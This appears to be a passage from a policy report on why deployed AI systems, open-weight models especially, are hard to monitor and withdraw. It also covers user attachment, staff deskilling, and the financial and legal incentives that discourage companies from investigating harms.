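One workshop participant told NIST that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." People can download these models and run them on their own computers, so the developer cannot see their conversations and may not know how many copies exist. The developer can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it cannot make anyone switch. Even if 95% of users switch, the remaining 5% may include the criminals who had the most reason to keep the faulty version.

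Monitoring open models requires other sources of data. Cloud companies can report how much their customers use the open models they host, and companies that build products on these models can collect complaints. Health records and national statistics work as well for open models as for closed ones, because they measure what happens to people, but they are just as slow.

Users' dependence can also make a hosted system hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the old model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 after giving two weeks' notice. If a company discovers that its companion chatbot harms the heaviest users, withdrawing it will be even harder, because those users may be the most distressed by losing it.

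At work, the obstacle is more often a loss of staff or skills. A hospital with too few doctors who can diagnose patients unaided would have to phase out a faulty diagnostic system while it recruited or retrained people, and patients would meanwhile remain exposed to the fault. Hospitals can prepare by regularly working without the system for a day and measuring how well they cope. This would also show whether the doctors' skills were declining.

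Rolling back a system removes the cause of a harm but may not undo the effects. Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot takes a day or so, but a user who has lost touch with friends will need much longer to rebuild those relationships.

### Why a company might not look

Monitoring costs money, and bad results can cost much more. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies had little incentive to report incidents or worry about harm to other people, and that customers might not pay for better monitoring. They also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get, such as in message counts or cancelled subscriptions.

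Legal risk can discourage research as well. Suppose a company believes there is a 20% chance that a popular feature is harming users. A study to settle the question would cost $1 million, and removing the feature would cost $50 million in revenue. If the company doesn't investigate and outsiders later prove the harm, it will pay $200 million in damages and fines.

Running the study and removing the feature if necessary would cost an expected $11 million (1 + 0.2 × 50). If outsiders have only a 10% chance of proving a real harm, ignoring the question would cost an expected $4 million (0.2 × 0.1 × 200), so a company that cared only about money would not run the study. If the outsiders' chance rose to 50%, the expected cost of ignoring the question would rise to $20 million, and the same company would run the study.

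Fines for failing to report are a weak incentive by comparison. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, and the law's reporting penalties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The duty to report also covers only incidents that meet the law's definition, and a company will seldom discover those if it isn't looking for slow harms. Giving independent researchers usage figures and data would create a stronger incentive. It would help them find harms themselves, and a company that expected them to succeed would have more reason to look first.
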